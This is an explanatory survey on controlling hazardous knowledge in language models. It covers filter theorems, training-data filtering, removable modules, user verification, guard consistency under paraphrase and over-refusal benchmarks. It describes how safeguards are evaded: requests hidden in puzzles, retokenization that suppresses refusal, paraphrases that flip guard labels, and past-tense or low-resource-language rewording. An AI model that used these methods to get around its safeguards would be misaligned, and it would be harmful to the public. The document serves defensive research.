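The theorems don't cover probes on a model's internal activity, because Ball and colleagues assume a *black-box* filter, one that can send requests to the model and read its answers but can't access its internals. A probe would not have to solve the puzzle, because the model solves it, and the hidden question should then leave some trace in the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues likewise conclude that auditors should have access to a model's weights. Glukhov and colleagues are more doubtful. In the 2024 version of their paper, they argue that internal activity is at best a proxy for what a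 text conveys, and that a classifier trained on it will make errors that attackers can exploit. This is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from probes, but it doesn't show how often they would catch an attack.

The proofs also depend on unproved assumptions about cryptography. A large quantum computer could solve the original squaring puzzle early, although researchers have since built puzzles on a mathematical problem that may resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the standards that NIST has approved against quantum attack. The theorems require only one secure kind of puzzle, so breaking a single candidate wouldn't overturn them.

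Ball and colleagues answer the general charge of contrivance by pointing out that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have repeatedly turned into real attacks. Their example is a 2016 theft from a program on Ethereum, a network that runs programs holding digital money. The program paid out before it updated its records, so a recipient could ask for the same money again before the first payment finished. People had regarded this flaw as a theoretical curiosity before a thief used it to take more than $60 million.

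The example is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is, because people remember the artificial weaknesses that became real and forget those that never did. Better evidence came within months of the first paper. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley, inspired by the time-lock idea, hid requests in a far simpler puzzle and got forbidden answers from several commercial models. The filters failed because they used less computation than the models they protected. This particular trick may be easy to block, but an operator who saves money by making a filter much weaker than the model still takes the risk that the theorem describes.

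### Security without a guarantee

Glukhov and colleagues still want developers to try to control hazardous answers, but to treat this as a problem in computer security, a field that has long dealt with tasks nobody can do perfectly. No program can recognise every computer virus, but companies still run virus scanners because catching most viruses is worthwhile. They also limit what each program may do, so that a virus the scanner misses can do less damage.

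The researchers also propose combining access controls with approved templates. An email assistant, for example, might summarise a message only in the form "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]". Someone can check every template beforehand, and a second program can handle the names and dates separately, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the parts of the system that could act on it. This gives a guarantee for a narrow task, but it would not work for a general chatbot.

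For a general service, the security approach means making attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice. Suppose a disguise gets past a filter once in fifty attempts. Someone who can try 500 times has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, chance of succeeding. If the service suspends the account after ten failures, the chance falls to about 18%. The suspension removes most of the risk from that account without any improvement to the filter, though a determined attacker might open more accounts.

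In *A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?*, a summary of his work with Glukhov, Shumailov (2023) warns that these defences will have limits too. He also suggests that harm may depend more on what someone intends to do with information than on what the information contains. If he is right, even a filter that interpreted every text perfectly would lack some of what it needs to judge harm, because two people with opposite purposes can ask for the same answer in the same words.

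## The case for restricting the knowledge or the user

Even a close reading of a request often doesn't reveal what the user intends. Some researchers and officials would therefore keep hazardous ideas out of the model, or let only approved people access them, so that the wording of a request would no longer matter much. Governments restricted ideas long before language models existed, and the US law on nuclear weapons is an unusually broad attempt to do so.

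### Laws that cover content in any wording

The Atomic Energy Act sets apart a category of information called Restricted Data. The Act's definition, given in the Department of Energy's glossary entry *Restricted Data*, covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when officials declassify or remove it. The definition doesn't depend on wording, so a paraphrase, a drawing and an equation that convey the same weapon design are all Restricted Data. This control is broader than copyright, which doesn't protect ideas.

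The definition doesn't depend on who had the idea, either. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born secret", or classified from the moment someone thinks of it. The New York Law Journal quotes a brief in which the government argued that a private writer's "original work product" could be Restricted Data. Two physicists who independently worked out the same bomb design would both be barred from sharing it, even though copyright law allows the two mapmakers to independently draw the same map.

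Congress accepted such a broad rule because it saw nuclear weapons as uniquely destructive and wanted to slow their spread, according to *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an Energy Department booklet. The booklet is meant to help people notice unmarked Restricted Data and is not a classification guide. A listed word is a reason to look more closely at a document, but the document's content determines whether it is secret.

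In 1979 the government used the law to try to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, said all his information came from unclassified sources. The magazine wanted to show that government secrecy about the bomb was futile. Its editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. Rewording alone would not have satisfied them, because the article had to convey less. The editors decided to publish it unchanged, and the government sued.

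In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) ordered the magazine not to publish the technical passages. The article contained concepts that he could not find in public sources. Some of the rest was public but scattered, and he thought Morland had needed skill to recognise and combine the relevant pieces. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country from pursuing "blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists working on chain reactions in the late 1930s, who did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions. No nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year. Warren wrote that once someone has the basic concepts, "the remainder of the process may easily follow", a risk that Bostrom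 later called an idea hazard.

Warren knew of no earlier order like this one against a publication in US history. He justified the order by arguing that a later court could correct the mistake if he had wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that resulted from publication.

The order did not keep the secret for long. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to identify published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Another newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret. The government then gave up, an appeals court lifted the order, and the article appeared in November, about six months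 late.

The lawsuit may even have helped anyone who wanted the information. In his published opinion, Warren quoted the physicist Hans Bethe's statement that the article described "the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons". This gave readers who had doubted that a freelance writer could get the design right a reason to trust the article. In Bostrom's terms, the lawsuit created an attention hazard.

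Open discussion suffered from more than the delay. When the magazine asked Warren to lift his order, he replied in a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read. Citizens could hardly argue that the secret was already public without naming the sources, and the department treated the identity of those sources as secret.

The law's effect is harder to judge. Warren pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. That is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because by his own account a country also needs the industry and the scientists to build one. Secrecy probably slowed some countries down, and Warren thought that even a delay could be very important.

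The government had also argued that it could classify information from public sources if someone compiled it into something that would do immediate and irreparable harm. Warren didn't need to rely on this argument, because he had found that some of the concepts weren't public. A narrower rule applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't, and if that connection meets the usual standard for classification.

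A tea company could use such a rule. It has an invoice for plain black tea, another for pine logs, and a maintenance record that mentions soot in the drying room. Each document is unremarkable alone, but anyone who reads all three can guess that the company smokes its leaves over pine. The rule lets the company restrict access to the folder containing all three while staff keep using each document separately. A blocklist could not do this, because none of the documents contains any wording to block.

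Under this rule, a reader can't tell from a single document whether it belongs to a secret set, so a cautious employee may hold back all three papers and deprive outsiders of harmless information too. The rule also does little once the pieces are public, because it doesn't stop a stranger from collecting them.

### Training a model without the knowledge

A government order not to publish could not make Morland forget what he had worked out. A developer, however, can prevent a model from learning something by choosing its training data.

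*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is a detailed test of this approach. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They first had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on worrying areas of biology. A program then searched the training data and flagged documents that contained two or more of those terms. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two and needed no further check. A trained classifier could then judge the flagged documents by their content and keep the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

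The researchers compared two versions. The stricter one used only the word list and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final phase. The milder one used the same list for the main data but added the classifier in the final phase, so it removed only 4.96% of documents there.

Filtering training documents with a plain word list is enough to keep much of a subject out of a model, because scientists who write about pathogens use the standard terms and have no reason to avoid them. But a word list does poorly against people who reword their requests. Mistakes also matter less when filtering documents, since each one removes a single text from hundreds of millions, whereas wrongly flagging a request leaves someone without an answer.

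The researchers measured the effect with harmless multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. They showed no apparent loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

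The researchers also tried *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that harmful material scrambles its internal activity. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. But after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still didn't know the biology. Apparently, circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, while filtering had kept the models from acquiring it.

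Someone who wants to restore the removed knowledge would train the model on biology papers rather than Wikipedia. In the hardest test of this kind, the researchers trained the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the sort of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, which typically fail within a few hundred steps.

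That is a large improvement, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which anyone could rent for about $100, and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The result is good evidence that filtering would stop a hobbyist. But a government or a well-funded group could train for much longer on many more papers, and the models might not withstand that.

The researchers also taught the models false biology, hoping to strengthen the effect. This made no clear difference, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores.

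### Material that the user supplies

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the conversation. In a test of 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, the filtered models did well when the relevant summary came with the question. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the summary, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

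*Deep Ignorance* partly answers this objection by arguing that someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model, so the model adds little. This is convincing when one page contains the whole answer, but less so when the answer is spread over forty papers that the model has to find, reconcile and explain to a beginner, which is the sort of work people use these models for.

A model may also work out the idea from related material. Suppose a developer removes every tea recipe from the training data but leaves in coffee recipes, the chemistry of dried leaves and novels in which people pour tea from a pot. A capable model could probably still infer that tea is made by steeping leaves in hot water for a few minutes. *Deep Ignorance* can't show how serious this problem is, because its models were small and even the unfiltered one got only about half of the original biology questions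 right. Filtering is likely to work less well as models get better at reasoning, unless developers also remove more of the surrounding science.

### Removable modules

Filtering also gives everyone the same model. If a vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows virology and the public doesn't, the developer has to train two models, which would be extremely expensive at the scale of today's leading ones.

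Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible way around this, which researchers at the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Training normally spreads what a model learns throughout the network. The new method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), adds a separate group of neurons, or module, to every layer for each category of dual-use knowledge. When the training text is about virology, the model can use all its existing knowledge to predict the next word, but training changes only the virology module because the general part of the network is frozen. Training on ordinary text works as usual. Afterwards, an operator can delete the virology module or keep it for approved users.

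When four categories can each be switched on or off, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Producing 16 such versions by filtering would take 16 training runs.

In the first test of GRAM, on children's stories sorted by topic, a model with one topic switched off performed almost exactly like a model that had never read those stories. The second test used web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability and resisted retraining about as well as filtering the data would have, without harming general performance. The results held at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between having a module and lacking it widened as the models grew.

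These results are preliminary. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which may not correspond closely to how much they would help someone with a real task. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The method also requires someone to sort the training text into categories, and if a virology paper is put in the general category, the general part of the network will learn from it. Deleting a module presumably does nothing about material that the user supplies.

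More fundamentally, some dangerous abilities may be inseparable from ordinary ones. An obscure programming language is easy to isolate because little else depends on it. But finding flaws in software takes much the same understanding of code as fixing them, so a module that held all the knowledge needed to find flaws would probably hold much of the knowledge needed to fix them. Anthropic acknowledges that GRAM and filtering may both be unable to separate such abilities cleanly.

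### Access by verified user

Even with a perfect set of modules, a service must decide who should get them. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that services check who users are before granting them access to dual-use knowledge. He argues that no filter can reliably infer this from a conversation, because users can make up any background. An identity document or a professional certificate is harder to fake.

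In his scheme, developers and subject experts sort sensitive topics into categories and attach a check to each. In biology, anyone could ask about the basics, users would have to prove their identity to get protocols for gene editing, and only people with a biosafety certificate could ask about the surface proteins of viruses. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. While the model writes an answer, the system classifies the answer and checks whether the user has the right credentials. If not, it can refuse and explain which check the user must complete. In doubtful cases it might let the answer through but log it for review.

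Such credential checks are much easier to defend when a service applies them only to questions it would otherwise refuse. No honest user is then worse off, and some get answers they couldn't get before. Biologists whose questions Fable 5 blocked might have welcomed the option. Extending the checks to questions that the service now answers freely makes some misuse harder but inconveniences everyone with a legitimate reason to ask. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but this is an average over all users, and nearly all of the inconvenience would fall on people who work in biology or study it.

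Wording still matters under this scheme, because something has to decide which category an answer belongs to. If that is a classifier, a user may be able to reword a restricted question until it looks like a basic one. Wybitul suggests monitoring which part of the model is active, though he had not tested this idea. If all the virology is in one module, a user who avoids activating that module also gets no virology. With GRAM, a service could take the simpler approach of giving unapproved users a version without the module, and would not have to classify their requests.

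OpenAI already limits some abilities to approved people. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that before broadly releasing its Astra model, the company said only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities.

Checks on users raise problems that filters on text don't, including risks to privacy. A service that ties real names to questions about pathogens has a record that a government might demand or a thief might steal, and some people will stop asking legitimate questions because of that record. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and auditing tools that protect users' identities, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

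Verification can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A biosafety certificate that is routine in one country may not exist in another, and a student or an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Wybitul suggests that services approve such people manually in the meantime. Manual approval is slow, and reviewers will have to judge strangers on little evidence.

Unapproved people can also get in through an approved user's account. A thief who steals a biologist's password can ask for anything the biologist could, in plain words and without a jailbreak. If a service approves 20,000 biologists and thieves get into one account in a thousand each year, they will gain full access to about 20 accounts a year. Some approved users might also sell or lend their accounts. Services can require a physical security key and look for sudden changes in how someone uses the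 account, but the safety of the knowledge still depends on the habits of thousands of people.

A credential also doesn't show what its holder intends. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the sender would have passed almost any check on identity and training. Verification still has a substantial benefit because it works best against people without expertise or connections, whom a model could help most.

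Open-weight models are the hardest problem for restricting access by user, because someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account to check, and developers can't recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* cites estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If that holds, restricting an ability to approved users gives the rest of the world about that long to prepare before open-weight models have it too, unless their developers remove it before release. Filtering would remove it, as would publishing a GRAM model with its sensitive modules deleted.

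### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are a hard case for every method in this section. Researchers at the two companies found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so there may have been no document about them to filter out. Keeping a model from finding them might mean removing much of its knowledge of mathematics.

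The companies instead restricted the findings. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say that they promptly told the US government, limited access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In July, by contrast, Anthropic publicly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because neither attack affected any system in use. A filter that went by topic would have treated both cases alike, but the companies' decision depended on whether anyone could use the result to do harm.

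The government may have wanted to go further. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it. The National Security Agency has since pushed back on such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*), but did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

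The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports secrecy about the details of weaknesses but not slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers should take care when disclosing weaknesses in systems that are in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she doesn't think anyone can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories", so slowing honest research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She also argues that people trust good encryption because others have tried hard to break it and failed. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, but her main point doesn't depend on it.

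The companies' own account supports her, because two laboratories reached these findings separately within months. Suppose eight other groups each have a one-in-five chance of finding the same weaknesses within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The true odds are unknown and depend partly on how much computing power the other groups have, but rediscovery becomes more likely with every group that becomes able to look.

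The announcement probably raised those odds, since every other group learned from it that there was something to find. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because banks, hospitals and governments have to replace their encryption, and few would hurry without knowing why. Unlike the design of a hydrogen bomb, this secret will matter much less once the new standards are adopted. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. Messages already intercepted and stored will still be at risk.

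Until then, the companies also have to stop their models from finding the weaknesses again for someone else. They say they are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models won't help develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Restricting access to the researchers' notes does not keep an idea secret if a model can work it out again on request, so the companies still depend on the model and its filters to recognise such a request however it is worded.

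## Do safeguards follow meaning when a request is reworded?

A filter that followed meaning would give the same verdict when someone changed only the wording, and a different verdict when someone kept most of the words but made a forbidden text harmless. Suppose a service forbids tea recipes, so its filter blocks "leave the leaves in the pot for three minutes". The filter should also block the same instruction with "180 seconds", but it should allow "leave the leaves on the lawn for three weeks", which has nothing to do with making tea.

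A guard model that learns to ignore changes in wording may also start to ignore changes in meaning.

### How often a paraphrase changes the label

Pinneri and Louizos measured how often paraphrasing an answer changes a guard's label. They tested a larger and a smaller version of three open guards: Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Each guard scores an answer from 0 to 1 for safety and labels it safe at 0.5 or above. A small language model paraphrased each answer, then discarded any paraphrase it judged to have changed the meaning. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41, so it labelled the second refusal unsafe.

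The *label flip rate* is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label, so it rises with the number of paraphrases per answer. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the label, testing one per answer would give a flip rate of 5%, while testing ten would give about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This measure makes sense when an attacker needs only one wording that works, but it makes results hard to compare between tests that use different numbers of paraphrases.

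Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original answers by score into confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 and above). Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the confidently unsafe answers had a paraphrase that the guard labelled safe. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe answers had a paraphrase labelled unsafe. The instability therefore mostly helps someone trying to get a harmful answer past the guard.

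The researchers reduced it with *consistency training*, which penalises a model for treating texts with the same meaning differently. If a guard gives n paraphrases the scores p₁ to pₙ, and p̂ is the target score for the whole set, the penalty is

L = (|p₁ − p̂| + |p₂ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n.

The answers don't need labels because the target comes from the guard's own scores. Suppose five wordings of the tea recipe score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, so training towards the mean would train the guard to treat all five as safe. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on how lopsided the scores are. When some wordings score far above the rest, as here, they use the 25th percentile, so the target is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.29. When the scores are balanced, they use the 40th percentile, which is also slightly cautious. But when some wordings score far below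 the rest, they use the 75th percentile, which trains the guard towards the wrong label if the low scores were correct.

After this training, the average flip rate of the larger Llama Guard fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and the average for all six guards fell from about 36% to 15%. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers rose slightly for five of the six guards.

These averages make the improvement look larger than it was because they give the three groups equal weight, although the groups probably differ greatly in size. A flip rate of 0.06% among one guard's confidently safe answers implies more than 1,500 such answers. The rates for confidently unsafe answers match very small groups, such as 5 out of 14 (35.71%) and 17 out of 32 (53.12%), where one or two answers can shift the rate by several points. Also, the three rates given for the larger Llama Guard after training average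 27.8%, not the reported 24.7%.

A more serious problem is that the average flip rate depends on how answers are grouped. When the researchers rescaled each guard's scores without changing any labels, the larger ShieldGemma's average flip rate fell from 29.8% to 1.1%, only because answers moved between groups. A fall in the average is therefore poor evidence that fewer labels flip.

An appendix gives a better measure by dividing the answers only at 0.5, where the label changes. Among answers that the larger Llama Guard labelled unsafe, the share with a paraphrase labelled safe fell from 59.1% to 50.0%. Across the six guards, the range fell from 59–80% to 34–65%. This is an improvement, but paraphrasing could still flip at least a third of the unsafe labels. Flips among safe answers rose for five of the six guards but stayed below 4%.

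A model could also become more consistent without being accurate. The smaller ShieldGemma's average flip rate fell by 81%, the largest relative drop, but it still labelled only 49% of the benchmark answers correctly, about as well as a coin toss.

Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the training worked for more than one style of paraphrase by rewording answers as legal prose, melodrama, Shakespearean English and pirate talk. Flips fell for all six guards among confidently unsafe answers, but rose for three among confidently safe answers, including the larger Llama Guard, where they went from 6.5% to 10.0%.

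Some of the flips may not be errors. When the researchers tested their paraphrase checker on sentence pairs that people had rated, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar. A stricter setting raised this to 83% but rejected many genuine paraphrases. One pair in the study was "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", which Llama Guard scored 0.21 and 0.90. The first instruction keeps everybody out, while the second keeps out only people without permission. Consistency training on pairs like this teaches a guard to ignore differences in meaning, and after training, the guard labelled both instructions unsafe.

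### The same letters in different pieces

*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) avoided this doubt by leaving every character of a request unchanged. Before a language model receives text, a program splits it into tokens, normally in one standard way. The word "teapot" might be split into "tea" and "pot", but it could also be split into "te", "ap" and "ot". Both splits spell the same word, so the meaning doesn't change. Anyone running an open-weight model can choose the split, though users of an ordinary chat service can't.

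The main model in the study, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, gave no unsafe answers when harmful requests were split in the standard way. The model gave unsafe answers to 40% of the requests when an automated search chose other ways to split them.

The search specifically weakened the signal that normally leads the model to refuse, though the model could still follow the requests. A probe that detected harmful requests from the model's internal activity was right every time with standard splits but only 32% of the time under the attack. The accuracy of a probe for the request's topic fell from 76% to 59%, but random splits lowered it just as much. When the researchers artificially restored the refusal signal, the model refused 79% of the requests it had previously answered.

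Wolf and colleagues then applied consistency training to the model. They gave a frozen copy each request in its standard form, gave the copy being trained the same request split in other ways, and penalised differences between their outputs. The attack's success rate fell from 40% to 2%, while the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful rose only from 6.5% to 6.8%. Ordinary training on the same splits, with written refusals and answers as targets, stopped the attack equally well but raised needless refusals to 23.5%.

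The model needed both harmful and harmless training requests to learn to ignore the split and respond to the content. With only harmless requests, the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time, even though the model's internal activity had become much more similar across splits. With only harmful requests, the model refused more than a third of ordinary instructions. In a test on a smaller model, using more splits of each request did not make up for having fewer distinct requests.

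Some of this robustness carried over to changes the model hadn't been trained on. With eight random spelling changes per request, the original model gave unsafe answers 19.5% of the time, and the consistency-trained models at most 1% of the time. But learning to ignore one kind of change in form evidently doesn't teach a model to ignore every other kind. On two of the three models, training to match outputs increased the success of a different attack, which adds text to the end of a request. Training to match internal activity at the end of the prompt instead made both attacks less successful on all three models, though on the two smaller ones it also reduced general ability more than the other training methods did.

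### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, is the usual test for needless refusals. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), it has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts are worded like harmful requests, the way a question about blowing up a balloon can sound like one about explosives.

Testers have to score safe and unsafe prompts separately. In *IndicGuard* (2026), one model refused none of the safe prompts but complied with about 41% of the unsafe ones. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on a fixed refusal message refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76% of the unsafe ones. The IndicGuard model would look better on the safe prompts alone, although it complied with a larger share of the unsafe ones.

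A good score on XSTest may also be a poor guide to how a model handles other borderline questions. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that XSTest results had a weak negative correlation with results on its own newly generated questions. On those questions, models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.836). *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* had found almost no such link. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement, since a cautious model is more likely to refuse harmless questions when they are close to forbidden ones.

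*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces many needless refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. A model trained to refuse "Can you help me make a video that sells fake tea?" learns to associate refusal with the fraud, but also with making a video and even with the phrase "Can you help me". The researchers call these harmless parts *refusal triggers*. When they removed the harmful part from each training request and tested a model on the rest, it refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though the training had also included harmless examples.

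Rewording the harmless requests while keeping every person, object and action lowered the refusal rate only to 70.6%. Dropping some of that content lowered it to 45.4%. The model had therefore learned to refuse what the requests were about, not just their exact words. Because these requests were harmless, the result shows that a safeguard can be stable under paraphrase because it has learned the topic rather than the harm.

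Xue and colleagues reduced the problem by turning the triggers into harmless training examples with helpful answers. 248 of these worked much better than about 22,000 general examples. One model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems after training with the general examples, but only 1% with the ones made from triggers. However, compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, and the model still refused 56% of a set of harmless requests written to mirror harmful ones.

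How developers write training refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the stock apology in a training refusal from the explanation that follows it. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on both parts, but 71% after training on the explanation alone. Explanations that named the specific harmful act raised this to 80%. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 2% to 4% on one test set and from 2% to 5% on another. Because a stock apology is the same for every request, a model can learn to produce it in response to superficial cues. To explain a particular danger, the model has to use more of the request's content.

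Single words still have a large effect. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Ending a request with one extra, irrelevant word associated with harm raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one ordinary word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word the researchers had identified as unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points.

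When asked in a separate chat, one of the models could often name the word that didn't belong, yet it still refused the request more often when that word was present. Most refusals in a related test treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. This makes the mistake a little more understandable, since a stray word about weapons can change what a request seems to ask for. That explanation doesn't apply to synonyms, which keep the meaning the same. Synonyms also made the models answer harmful requests more often, so sensitivity to particular words causes both needless refusals and missed harm.

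### Rewording on purpose

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that the leading models of the time often answered harmful requests reworded in the past tense. Training could make GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse these requests, but the first version that refused all of them also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%.

Some next-generation models still had this weakness. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 after Anthropic had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. The two Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that they were particularly vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense. These results are evidence about trained refusals, not about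 filters such as Constitutional Classifiers, whose training data include reworded copies of each example.

More recent models resist simple disguises well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts, a single persuasive reframing in 0.4% to 7.6%, and rewriting that adapted to the model's refusals in about 5% to 9%.

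This pattern is somewhat encouraging for meaning filters. Developers can evidently teach a model to recognize a request after a known change of form, and the retokenization study suggests that they can sometimes do so without many more needless refusals. But an attacker who adapts can look for a change that the training didn't cover. Persuasive reframing is even harder to handle because it often changes more than the wording, and may add a purpose or setting that the filter can't check.

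An output check avoids part of that difficulty. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. In principle, a filter built from the same judges could have stopped every jailbreak in the count, but it would have been expensive and might have blocked many harmless answers. The judges' ratings also differed widely. Of the 6,840 answers flagged by a first automated check, four judges each rated between 58% and 67% harmful, while the fifth rated only 20% harmful. All five rated the same answers, so the disagreement was about the threshold for harm, and making a filter more consistent across paraphrases would not resolve it.

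## Does refusal carry over into other languages?

Translation changes nearly every word of a request but keeps the idea. A German version of the banned tea sentence is "Zwei Löffel Blätter drei Minuten in heißem Wasser ziehen lassen", and the only word it shares with the English is "in". An English wording filter has nothing to match, so translation is a good test of whether a safeguard responds to the idea.

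A translated prompt is a reliable test of refusal only if the translation is good and the model can read the language. Both conditions are hardest to meet in *low-resource languages*, which have little text available for training models. Safeguards are also most likely to fail in these languages, so it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from a failed safeguard, a poor translation, or the model's weak grasp of the language.

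In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4. The share that got past its safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). A request counted towards the 79% if it succeeded in any one of several languages, so the rate for a single language was lower. In high-resource languages the share stayed below 15%, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). Yue Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests with native speakers' translations into nine other languages, and found that requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful answers as those in high-resource ones.

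### The gap in newer models

The leading models have since closed most of this gap, at least on MultiJail. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 answers in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 22.2% of those in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

Three models account for that difference. Unsafe answers were more common in the low-resource languages by 17.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5 7.8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. The other ten models were, on average, very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models had gaps within one point. Lee and colleagues write that Google's did too, but their list shows Gemini 3 Pro doing 2.8 points worse in low-resource languages.

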